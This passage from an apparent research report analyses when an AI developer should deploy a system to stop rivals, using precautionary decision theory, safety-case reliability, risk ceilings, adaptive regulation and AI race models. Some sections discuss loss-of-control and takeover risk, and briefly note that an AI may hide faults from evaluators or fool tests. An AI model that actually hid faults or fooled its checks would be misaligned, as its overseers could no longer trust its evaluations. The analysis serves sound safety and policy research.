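Suppose the developer can act at a 20 percent risk or let a rival act with a system that carries a 50 percent risk. The worst outcome is the same either way, so maximin gives a tie. Neither choice is nearly certain to be safe. Another version, from the philosopher Martin Peterson, rules out every option with any chance of an outcome below some minimum, so it would reject both.

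A rule called minimax regret also gives a tie. It compares each outcome with the best that a different choice could have achieved in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Acting has its largest shortfall if the developer's AI is misaligned and the rival's is safe, waiting has its largest if the reverse is true, and the two are equal.

Sunstein is the best-known advocate of the paralysis objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids both regulating and failing to regulate, because both carry risks to health and safety. Steel treats this objection as half of a dilemma, in which weak versions of the principle seem trivial, since hardly anyone demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and strong versions contradict themselves. Requiring a minimum of evidence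 before the principle applies doesn't solve the problem, because the evidence for both dangers may exceed that minimum.

Considering only one danger would avoid the contradiction. Sandin suggests that when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics as a precaution, the relevant danger is infection, not the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a serious, well-known side effect. A safety team that considered only the danger from its own AI would make this mistake, as would a strategy team that considered only the danger from a rival's.

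### Comparing the evidence

A better reply is that the two dangers are rarely equal. Jeroen Hopster, who writes on climate uncertainty, observes that scholars of precaution agree at least that a threat must be a realistic possibility to justify precaution. Its defenders also accept that a precaution shouldn't raise the overall threat. A developer would then have to ask which catastrophe is more likely and which has better evidence.

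For the rival's AI to cause a catastrophe, the rival has to build a comparable system and deploy it, the system has to be misaligned, and the rest of the world has to fail to contain it. A developer that launches has already completed the first two steps itself. This gives some support to a stricter bar, particularly when the rival is far behind or undecided. But this is an argument about the probabilities of the rival's steps, which the formulas already include in h and R.

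Some defenders of a stricter bar would deliberately lean towards pessimism. The German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed giving gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones. But q and R tend to move together, so a consistent pessimist has to raise both estimates. Suppose q is 10 percent, R is 20 percent and the intervention has an even chance of working. The act-or-never threshold is then 11 percent, so acting is barely acceptable. If a pessimist doubles both risks, q becomes 20 percent and the threshold rises to 25 percent, which makes acting acceptable by a wider margin.

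The second premise might seem to justify a stricter bar on its own. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two attitudes that could support precaution. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of options whose probabilities are unclear, and risk aversion means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are precise.

Ambiguity can change the decision in either direction. Suppose the chance of success is between 70 and 90 percent if the developer acts, and between 75 and 80 percent if it waits. Acting is better at the midpoints, but someone who judges each option by its lowest plausible chance would wait. Now suppose the developer knows so little about the rival that the range for waiting is 65 to 99 percent. Waiting is now better at the midpoints, but the same cautious person would act. Developers usually know less about their rivals' systems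 than about their own, so dislike of ambiguity may well be a reason to intervene.

A fixed threshold is also hard to apply when the estimates are this vague. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, argues that precautionary rules for AI systems that might be able to suffer have this problem, because nobody can say with confidence whether precautions are due when the margin of error spans the threshold. A developer whose estimate of q runs from 3 to 30 percent has the same difficulty with a bar of 12.5 percent.

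### Causing a catastrophe and failing to prevent one

Most people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. In philosophers' terms, negative duties not to harm people are weightier than positive duties to help them. The developer would have caused the harm if its own AI destroyed humanity, but would only have failed to prevent it if the rival's AI did. This difference gives the third premise some support even when both outcomes are equally terrible for the victims.

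The size of the effect depends on how much more a catastrophe counts when the developer causes it. Call this weight w. If the developer minimises the weighted risk, the break-even risk from the rival model becomes

q* = hR / (w(a + h))

so giving double weight to one's own catastrophes halves the bar. The table applies this to the earlier worked example, where h is 5 percent a month, R is 50 percent, a is 15 percent a month and q starts at 40 percent.

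| Weight w | Break-even risk | Best wait in months | Chance that the developer causes a catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe from either AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 7.8 | 8.5% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 12.4 | 3.4% | 26.4% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 18.5 | 1.0% | 31.1% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 23.1 | 0.4% | 34.6% |

A weight of 2 cuts the developer's own chance of causing a catastrophe by more than half and raises the total risk by less than two percentage points. At a weight of 10, the developer has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, but humanity's total risk is 10 percentage points higher than it needs to be. A moderate preference for not doing harm therefore adds little to the total risk here, while a strong one greatly increases the expected number of deaths so that someone else is responsible for them.

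Steel rejects the distinction between negative and positive duties as a general defence of precaution. Precautionary principles mostly serve to justify regulation, which is itself an action. Any harm from the regulation would break a negative duty, while the reason for regulating is only a positive duty to protect people. But his objection helps the case for a stricter bar on intervention, because a developer that uses AI to stop other people's projects is in the regulator's position, and the weightier negative duty counts against intervening.

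The distinction is less clear for a developer that helped create the danger. Rivals catch up partly by copying the leader, and a leading company whose work made a rival's AI possible is not fully a bystander. Someone could also argue that staff who built a system to stop a rival and then left it unused did more than stand by.

### Precautions that defeat themselves

Steel answers the paralysis objection with proportionality, which he divides into two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also count against that precaution. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet the first requirement. He gives pre-emptive war, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, as an example of something that might fail the consistency requirement.

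A decisive intervention resembles a pre-emptive war in that the argument for it can also count against it. Suppose a developer argues that people must stop any AI that might cause human extinction, and proposes to use its own AI to do so. If the developer's AI might also cause extinction, the same argument rules out using it.

The developer could raise the standard of evidence, perhaps by requiring people to stop any AI for which there is strong evidence of misalignment. If investigators have caught the rival's system deceiving its makers, and the developer's system has passed much better tests, the intervention may then be consistent. Steel's method is to choose the safety target first and then the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. For an intervention, this means the evidence against the rival's AI has to be clearly stronger than the evidence against the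 developer's, so slightly better odds would not be enough.

Refusing to act doesn't automatically satisfy the precautionary principle. If refusing leaves the world exposed to an AI that is just as suspect, the same version of the principle also counts against refusing. Steel also holds that uncertainty must not become a reason for endless delay, so a developer can't meet his standard by repeatedly ordering more tests.

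Smaller measures, such as patching software, meet these requirements best because they don't use an unproven AI to control other people's projects. One that works is also likely to be cheaper than an intervention. If none would work in time, Steel's requirements may rule out both intervening and waiting, and the developer would then need another way to decide.

### When aversion to risk matters

Lara Buchak offers a more exact alternative in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019). She argues that two reasonable people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, and still choose differently because one gives more weight to bad outcomes. Her theory of risk-weighted expected utility includes this weighting in the calculation.

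To use it, order the possible outcomes from worst to best. Start with the value of the worst outcome, then add each improvement over the next-worst outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. With three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, the total is

u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂)

Here P₂ is the chance of getting at least the second outcome, P₃ is the chance of getting the third, and r is the person's risk function. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², improvements that come only in lucky cases count for less, so the person is cautious.

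In one of Buchak's examples, a student has a 99 percent chance of a legal career worth 1 and a 10 percent chance of a musical career worth 10. Failure in either is worth nothing. Music has a slightly higher expected value, 1 compared with 0.99. If the probabilities are squared before they are used as weights, law comes out ahead, at 0.98 compared with 0.1.

In the models where a developer only wants to avoid catastrophe, this attitude to risk doesn't change how safe the AI must be. If success is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0, the risk-weighted value of an option is r(p), where p is its chance of success. Buchak assumes that moving probability from a bad outcome to a good one always makes an option better, so r always rises with p. An option with an 80 percent chance of success therefore beats one with 76 percent, whether r leaves those probabilities unchanged or squares them to 0.64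 and 0.58. Developers should choose the option more likely to succeed whatever their attitude to risk, so the break-even formula is the same for all of them.

Risk aversion matters once there is an outcome between success and catastrophe. Suppose waiting might lead to a lasting agreement under which humanity is safe but gives up some of what advanced AI could offer. Let that outcome be worth 0.8.

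| Choice | Possible outcomes | Expected value | Value with squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 80% chance of 1, otherwise 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Wait | 95% chance of 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Expected value favours acting in this case, as it would permit acting at any residual risk below 24 percent. Precaution sets a stricter bar here, because squaring the weights lowers the limit to 15 percent and the risk-weighted calculation then favours waiting.

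The result still depends on waiting being fairly safe. With the other figures unchanged, squared weights favour waiting only if it avoids catastrophe at least 89 percent of the time. If a rival makes waiting more dangerous than that, even a cautious developer should act. Intervening can also be the option that leads to the middle outcome. It might be very likely to prevent catastrophe but leave the world poorer or more tightly controlled, while waiting offers a smaller chance of everything going well. Risk aversion would then favour intervening.

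Buchak developed this argument for climate policy. In her illustration, limiting emissions lowers the chance of extreme warming from 5 to 1 percent but gives up some prosperity. Unlimited emissions have the higher expected value, even for future generations, but a sufficiently cautious decision-maker would still limit them. A developer facing a rival can't assume that waiting lowers the chance of disaster as limiting emissions does.

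She also proposes that anyone choosing for other people should assume those people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, unless there is reason to think otherwise. For example, a driver who discovers broken seat belts needs the passengers' permission to drive, but not to arrive late because of the repair. She tentatively suggests that the most cautious reasonable person gives the worse half of outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half. Squared weights correspond to a ratio of three. Raising the exponent from 2 to about 2.5, which matches her limit, lowers the highest acceptable risk in the table from 15 to 13 percent. She regards maximin as unreasonable because it gives weight only to the worst outcome.

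### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists in Berkeley, California, began to work out how an atomic bomb might function. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of the explosion might start nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. The group's leader, Robert Oppenheimer, took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the American bomb programme. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself.

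German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and many of the physicists were refugees who feared that Hitler might get a bomb first. Even so, Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. In Buchak's theory, a German victory would count as a middle outcome, because it would have been terrible but people would have survived it.

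In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and reported that the project would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculation came out slightly lower. Bethe disputed this in 1976, writing that ignition was impossible and that probabilities had nothing to do with it. Compton may have been describing a standard he had in mind, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

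The best-known calculation gives no such probability. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote it up in August 1946, a year after the first test. They found that hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

By the time of the test on July 16, 1945, the original reason for taking any risk had gone. Allied investigators had learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Germany had surrendered in May. The war with Japan was still killing large numbers of people, and American leaders were thinking about the Soviet Union, but neither danger was comparable to the end of life on Earth. In the rival model, the break-even risk is zero when there is no rival hazard.

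If the three-in-a-million figure had been a real estimate, concern for future generations would easily have justified a long delay. At the rate given in Bostrom's 2003 paper, removing a risk of that size is worth waiting about 3,000 years. Among the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, the risk amounted to only about 7,000 expected deaths, so someone who counted only those people might have preferred to end the war sooner.

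Risk aversion can't explain such a strict bar. With squared weights, a very small chance of catastrophe counts for about twice its probability, and at Buchak's limit it counts for about two and a half times. That is far too little to cut the acceptable risk from 12.5 percent to three in a million. The difference has to come from the value of the future, the absence of a dangerous rival, or how easily the risk can be reduced.

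Any estimate this small is also open to doubt. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, two and a half times the prediction, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. The chance that a safety argument contains an error can be much larger than the risk it estimates, so a developer should be suspicious of a very low value for q.

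In May 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI safety campaigner, called on AI companies to calculate a comparable figure, the probability of losing control, before they release superintelligence. He and three students named this probability the "Compton constant". Tegmark estimated it at about 90 percent.

His proposal would put the burden of proof on the companies and let outsiders examine the reasoning behind each number. But the calculation would be much less reliable than the one for the atmosphere. Physicists could compare how fast hot air gains and loses energy, using laws they had tested in other settings. Nobody has a similar law for predicting whether an AI that behaves well in testing will still do so once it has the power to stop its rivals. A board would also need an estimate of the danger from waiting. For the atomic bomb, that danger had largely disappeared before the test.

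## Setting the bar when nobody knows how fast safety work pays off

The break-even rule turns four numbers into a launch date, but a developer can't measure any of them directly. The bar was 12.5 percent in the earlier worked example. If an honest team could defend any h from 2.5 to 10 percent a month, any R from 25 to 75 percent and any a from 7.5 to 30 percent a month, the bar could be anywhere from about 2 to 43 percent. A system with a 15 percent residual risk might be ready today, or it might need another seven months of work. The 15 percent is also an estimate, and the argument behind it may contain a mistake.

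### When the safety argument may be wrong

When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, they give its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate that figure from the one a decision-maker needs:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

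Suppose a safety team reports a risk of 0.1 percent, but the board thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the team's argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 20 percent. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1 percentage point to the total risk, and the possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under 0.1. The board should therefore work with about 1.1 percent, eleven times the reported figure. More detailed work within the same argument would hardly help, because even if the team cut its own figure to 0.01 percent, the total would still be about 1 percent.

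The correction matters mostly when the reported risk is small. With the same doubts, a reported 10 percent becomes 10.5 percent, and a reported 30 percent becomes 29.5 percent. Doubt about an argument can move an estimate either way, but it can raise a very low estimate much more than it can lower it.

Serious errors are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also describe the safety report that justified switching on a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the report treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed the alternative. Their corrected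 estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, so the report's conclusion held even though its argument was flawed.

A 5 percent chance of a flaw may be optimistic for AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a seven-part fragment of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The fragment is meant to show that an AI can't give hackers dangerous help. To be 95 percent confident in that conclusion, an evaluator would have to be 99.3 percent confident in each part, assuming that the parts are independent and must all hold. A developer planning a decisive intervention can't argue that its powerful system is unable to do harm, so it has to show that the system is trustworthy or well controlled.

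Independent arguments reduce the problem. If the team in the example had a second, independent argument, also with a 5 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.25 percent, and the total risk would fall to about 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for using several arguments, each meant to hold even if the earlier ones were wrong. Behavioural tests and readings of an AI's internal states could be combined in a similar way, but only if an AI that fooled one would not usually fool the other.

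A hidden flaw also affects the break-even rule. Let f be the part of the residual risk that further work of the same kind can't reduce. The bar then becomes (hR + af) / (a + h). If f is 5 of the original 40 percentage points in the worked example, the bar rises from 12.5 to about 16 percent, and the best date is less than a week earlier. A developer unaware of the flaw would therefore choose nearly the right date but launch a more dangerous system than it realised.

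### A risk ceiling and a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) considers a regulator that must choose its rules before it knows how productive safety research is, the least understood of the four numbers. The regulator wants to make two promises. The first is a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control. The second is a deadline for every advance in AI, because a rival would otherwise take the lead.

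In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research on making AI more capable, and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Total computing power doubles every six months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects every later model as well as the current one:

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × exp(−S)

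Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard. The danger term in brackets grows as models become more capable, so knowledge has to grow quickly to keep the hazard from rising.

Gan's scenario begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, with three-quarters of that risk in the last three months. The promise to keep the combined risk from three leading companies to about 4.9 percent a month can conflict with the promise that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late.

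1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. At that rate, a catastrophe within one month would be about 94 percent likely.
2. Reducing the hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
4. Development can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

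Since 17.2 is 0.57 times 30, both promises can hold only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as it is in the scenario. Below that level, extra computing power isn't enough to keep both, because raising safety research's share of computing power from 5 to 100 percent speeds up learning only 2.7 times. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns.

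This calculation is generous because it assumes all computing power goes to safety for 30 months. A workable plan has to leave some for building the stronger models, so it needs more productive safety research.

### Learn first, then replay development

Gan's plan is to stop improving the AI for a year and put all computing power into safety research. The company then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can do the same capability research with 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent goes to safety until development ends in month 30.

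Under the plan, both promises hold if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results neither provide a plan nor rule one out. At 0.69, the plan's chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. If research is as productive as assumed, the chance is 2 percent under the plan and 75 percent at full speed, and full speed would be even more dangerous if research were weaker.

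This leaves customers without service for 30 months. They lose all the value from the first two years and 13 percent of the value over five years. The five-year percentage is much lower because most of the value comes late, when models are better and computing power is more plentiful. A regulator confident that research is at least as productive as assumed could use a version with 7.5 months of learning, which reduces the five-year loss to 4.1 percent. At the assumed productivity, that version carries an 8 percent risk instead of 2 percent.

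The plan depends on computing power continuing to double every six months, whatever the company does. A company with no customers for two and a half years might struggle to pay for that. The plan also depends on lessons from early models still applying to later ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value, research must be at least 1.07 times as productive as assumed for the plan to work.

Gan also tests an idea similar to Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause later, by moving a 12-month pause to different dates. If either stronger models triple the productivity of safety research or half of early knowledge fades, pausing at the start is best, or practically as good as any later date. If both are true, the best date is about nine months in, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

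Total risk under a monthly ceiling depends on how long the ceiling applies. Thirty months at Gan's ceiling would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A company might also meet the ceiling mainly by slowing development and moving the freed computing power to safety research. If that research is a quarter as productive as assumed, this takes 52 extra months. When Gan holds the risk of full-speed development at 75 percent, the slower path raises the risk to 95 percent because the company spends so much longer with dangerous models. By contrast, rules that fix how computing power is divided keep development on a known schedule, but their effect on risk depends on how productive safety research is. One such rule lowers the risk by 15 percentage points if the research is a quarter as productive as assumed, but raises it by 5 points if the research achieves nothing.

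The ceiling and the break-even rule therefore differ most when safety work is weak. Weaker research lengthens the wait under a fixed ceiling but can justify acting at once under the break-even rule.

### One group's judgments

The main inputs to Gan's scenario come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. They include the 18 months of development, the 75 percent risk at full speed, the one year a rival would need to catch up, and a fall in risk to about 40 percent if assessors enforced a risk limit. The group gave its risk figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment.

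Gan treats the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce it. At the usual 5 percent share of computing power, each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 are fractions of this "assumed productivity", which nobody has measured. Gan chose the shares of computing power and the diminishing returns as illustrations.

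The thresholds depend less on some of these judgments than on others. Both stay the same if the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent and the ceiling falls in proportion. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, they fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but the five-year loss to customers rises from 13 to 43 percent.

Other judgments of how much time reduces the risk differ widely. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent if international cooperation allows ten years of safety work, and at 75 percent if there is almost no dedicated effort. In Gan's units, that is a little over four halvings of the total hazard in ten years, while the AI Futures Project's figures imply almost one and a half in a single year. The comparison is rough, because Greenblatt's plans also differ in political support and resources, but it suggests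 that safety progress could slow greatly after the first year.

Gan's model also has a fixed deadline instead of a rival. Against the rival from the worked example, the company would have a 45 percent chance of losing its lead in the learning year alone.

### Average, worst case or adaptation

A developer that doesn't know the value of a can still choose a date, but the date depends on how it handles that uncertainty. Suppose h is 5 percent a month, R is 50 percent and the developer's system starts with a 20 percent residual risk. Safety work either achieves nothing or lowers the risk by 20 percent a month, which is close to the fastest rate in Gan's scenario. The developer considers the two equally likely.

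| Approach | When to act | Chance of success if work achieves nothing | If work is productive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard against the worst case | At once | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Average over the possibilities | 1.1 months | 78.4% | 82.2% | 80.3% |
| Adapt after one month | 1 or 3.5 months | 78.5% | 83.6% | 81.1% |

The developer has to compare the average chance of success on each date. If it instead averages the two rates and puts the result, 10 percent a month, into the break-even formula, it will wait 1.8 months, which is too long. As work continues, the possibility that it achieves nothing accounts for more of the remaining risk, so the expected gain from another month shrinks faster than the formula implies.

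A developer guarding against the worst case here should act immediately, because if safety work is useless, waiting can only hurt. The answer depends on which number the developer is pessimistic about. Suppose it knows that safety work lowers the risk by 20 percent a month. With a starting risk of 20 percent and a 5 percent monthly chance that the rival deploys, it would wait 3.5 months. If it fears that the starting risk was 40 percent, it should wait 6.9 months. If it fears only that the rival's monthly chance of deploying is 10 percent, it should wait less than one month. Gan's regulator also prepares for the least productive research it can't rule out, but it has promised to stay below a ceiling, so its pessimism makes the period of safety work longer.

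The third approach replaces the fixed date with a rule. After one month, the developer checks whether the safety work is reducing the risk, then acts if it isn't or continues to 3.5 months if it is. This does better than the best fixed date if the evidence arrives within about two months. After that, the danger from the rival outweighs the value of what the developer could learn.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) give a more general argument for adaptive rules. They study a regulator overseeing a company that may know more than the regulator does, and may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than society does. The company learns about the technology both by expanding it, which can't be reversed, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. They propose that the regulator cap how far the company may expand in each period, based on the evidence available by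 then.

The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. If the company always expands up to the cap, society gets the same result as if the regulator were in charge. A company that stays below the cap has either learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping. Society has at least as much reason for caution as the company does, so the slower path can't make society worse off on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better guarantee across all the ways the company might learn and all the company preferences they consider. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a similar result for limits that tighten or loosen with the regulator's beliefs.

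Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the adaptive cap is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to give in has less reason to obey. The result still holds if waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer, but the model doesn't include a rival to the regulator. A regulator with a rival would have to account for the danger of losing the lead when working out its own best path, and they don't prove that the guarantee would still hold.

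An adaptive rule lets the length of testing depend on what is learned along the way. Under Gan's plan, for example, a regulator could plan for a full year of learning but resume development after 7.5 months if it was confident by then that research was at least as productive as assumed. Counting the faults found and fixed would not justify that confidence, because the AI may be hiding others.

In the example, suppose safety work achieves nothing but appears to succeed. The developer waits 3.5 months, then launches a system it believes has a 10 percent risk when the risk is still 20 percent. Its chance of success is 75 percent, compared with 80 percent if it had acted at once. A developer that takes such signs at face value still does better by adapting than by choosing the best fixed date, as long as useless work looks productive less than about half the time.

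## What changes when rivals reason the same way

So far, this report has treated the rival hazard h as a fixed number that the developer estimates. But a rival chooses its launch date partly by guessing what the developer will do. If each side accepts more risk because the other might go first, h rises for both, which gives each a reason to accept even more risk.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

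In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

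When everyone knows everyone's capability, the result is simple. Suppose the top team leads the second by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, so winning would be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when

s = Δ / e

and this is the most safety the leader can afford. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader's AI has only a 30 percent chance of working. If enmity is 0.5, the chance is 60 percent.

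The table gives the risk of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because the runner-up is likely to be closer. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

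Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell when the race is close enough for cutting corners on safety to be worthwhile. The risk is usually higher when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, though this can reverse when both μ and e are low.

The model leaves out time, so each team picks its safety level once and can't respond to what a rival does. It still suggests a drawback to planning a decisive intervention. A rival that expects the winner to shut it down has more to lose from coming second, which amounts to higher enmity (e). If e rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the safety level that a team with a lead of 0.3 can maintain falls from 60 percent to 40.

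### When a shared catastrophe doesn't deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, lets safety grow with research time. Two countries work on AI, and after τ months the probability π that it is aligned is 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the rate at which they learn about safety. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the AI is aligned. If it is misaligned, both countries suffer a loss D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

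leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Each country would rather lead than follow whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the prize is worth 50, deploying costs 10, each country loses 100 in a catastrophe (D), and λ is 15 percent a month. Each country prefers leading to following after 1.5 months, when the risk of catastrophe is still 80 percent. Deploying has a positive expected value for the leader only after 8.8 months, when the risk is 27 percent. If the leader also counted the other country's losses, it would wait 12.2 months, until the risk was 16 percent. Tan calls the conditions in which a country prefers to deploy first, even though it expects to lose by deploying, the "suicide region". In this example the region lasts from 1.5 to 8.8 months, and doubling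 D would extend its end to 12.2 months without changing its start.

The result depends on the winner taking nearly everything. In this example, guaranteeing the follower about 38 percent of the prize would close the gap. The result also compares leading and following at the same date, which assumes that the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system as soon as the developer held back. If the rival might wait too, holding back could bring a safer launch later, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan acknowledges that an earlier study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that restraint can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first, and explains that they modelled the choice before the race begins. Tan's result therefore better explains why a race is hard to leave than why developers must enter one.

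The whole result also depends on the prize, because a developer that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would have no reason to go first if both systems were equally dangerous. It would have a reason only if it thought its own system was safer, which is the usual argument for a decisive intervention. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium" and sets it equal to D times the difference in the probability of alignment. In the example, a 10-point difference is worth 10, enough to cover the cost of deploying, so a country would rather lead even if the prize were worthless. The more it fears catastrophe, the stronger this incentive becomes. Both countries can believe their own system is safer, though at least one must be wrong.

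### How the accepted risk climbs

The break-even rule can produce the same spiral even without a prize. Two developers might have identical systems, each with a starting risk of 40 percent that safety work lowers by 15 percent a month. Each believes the other's system would carry a 50 percent risk whenever it launched, and each first assumes a rival hazard of 5 percent a month. As in the earlier example, both plan to launch after 7.8 months, at a risk of 12.5 percent.

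Each rival can work out that the other is making the same plan. Each then expects the other to launch in 7.8 months on average rather than 20, a hazard of about 13 percent a month. This raises the misalignment risk each will accept and shortens how long each will wait, and both can work that out too.

| Round of reasoning | Expected rival hazard, per month | Break-even risk | Planned wait |
|---|---|---|---|
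| 1 | 5% | 12.5% | 7.8 months |
| 2 | 13% | 23% | 3.7 months |
| 3 | 27% | 32% | 1.4 months |
| 4 | 70% | 41% | None |

By the fourth round both developers launch immediately, at a risk of 40 percent, even though the technology hasn't changed. Faster safety work wouldn't stop the climb, because it would bring both planned dates forward. But if each developer put the rival's risk at only 20 percent, the bar would settle at about 7.5 percent. In this example, the climb stops before immediate launch only if each developer thinks the rival's system is less dangerous than its own was at the start.

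If the developers knew that their systems were identical, neither would lose any safety by letting the other go first. Credible evidence about both systems could therefore end the spiral, even if it showed that both were dangerous.

### Stopping when the other side can see it

When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask when two such firms would stop on their own.

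In the model, the two firms advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and stopping is permanent. Better technology raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's. As long as either firm is advancing, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. The risk disappears once both have stopped.

A firm whose rival has already stopped keeps going only while its profits are growing at a higher percentage rate than the disaster hazard. Once the technology is dangerous enough that such a firm would stop, either firm can end the race by stopping, because the other sees this immediately and stops too. Neither firm therefore goes past that point. But they also don't stop before the point that a monopolist would choose, and since firms in the model care only about their own profits, that point could still be far too dangerous for everyone else.

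If news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. When the average delay is long enough, racing until disaster can sustain itself, although the firms might still manage to stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, with time measured in years, constant racing brings disaster after one year on average, and racing until disaster can sustain itself only if the average delay is over 15 years. Two firms that trust each other can thus tolerate very slow monitoring in this example. With faster news, the firms always stop eventually, but each would like to stop second, so they may keep racing after it is safe to stop, for a time roughly proportional to the delay.

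Distrust does much more damage. Suppose each firm fears that the other may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With the same figures and an average delay of two years, the formulas give three zones:

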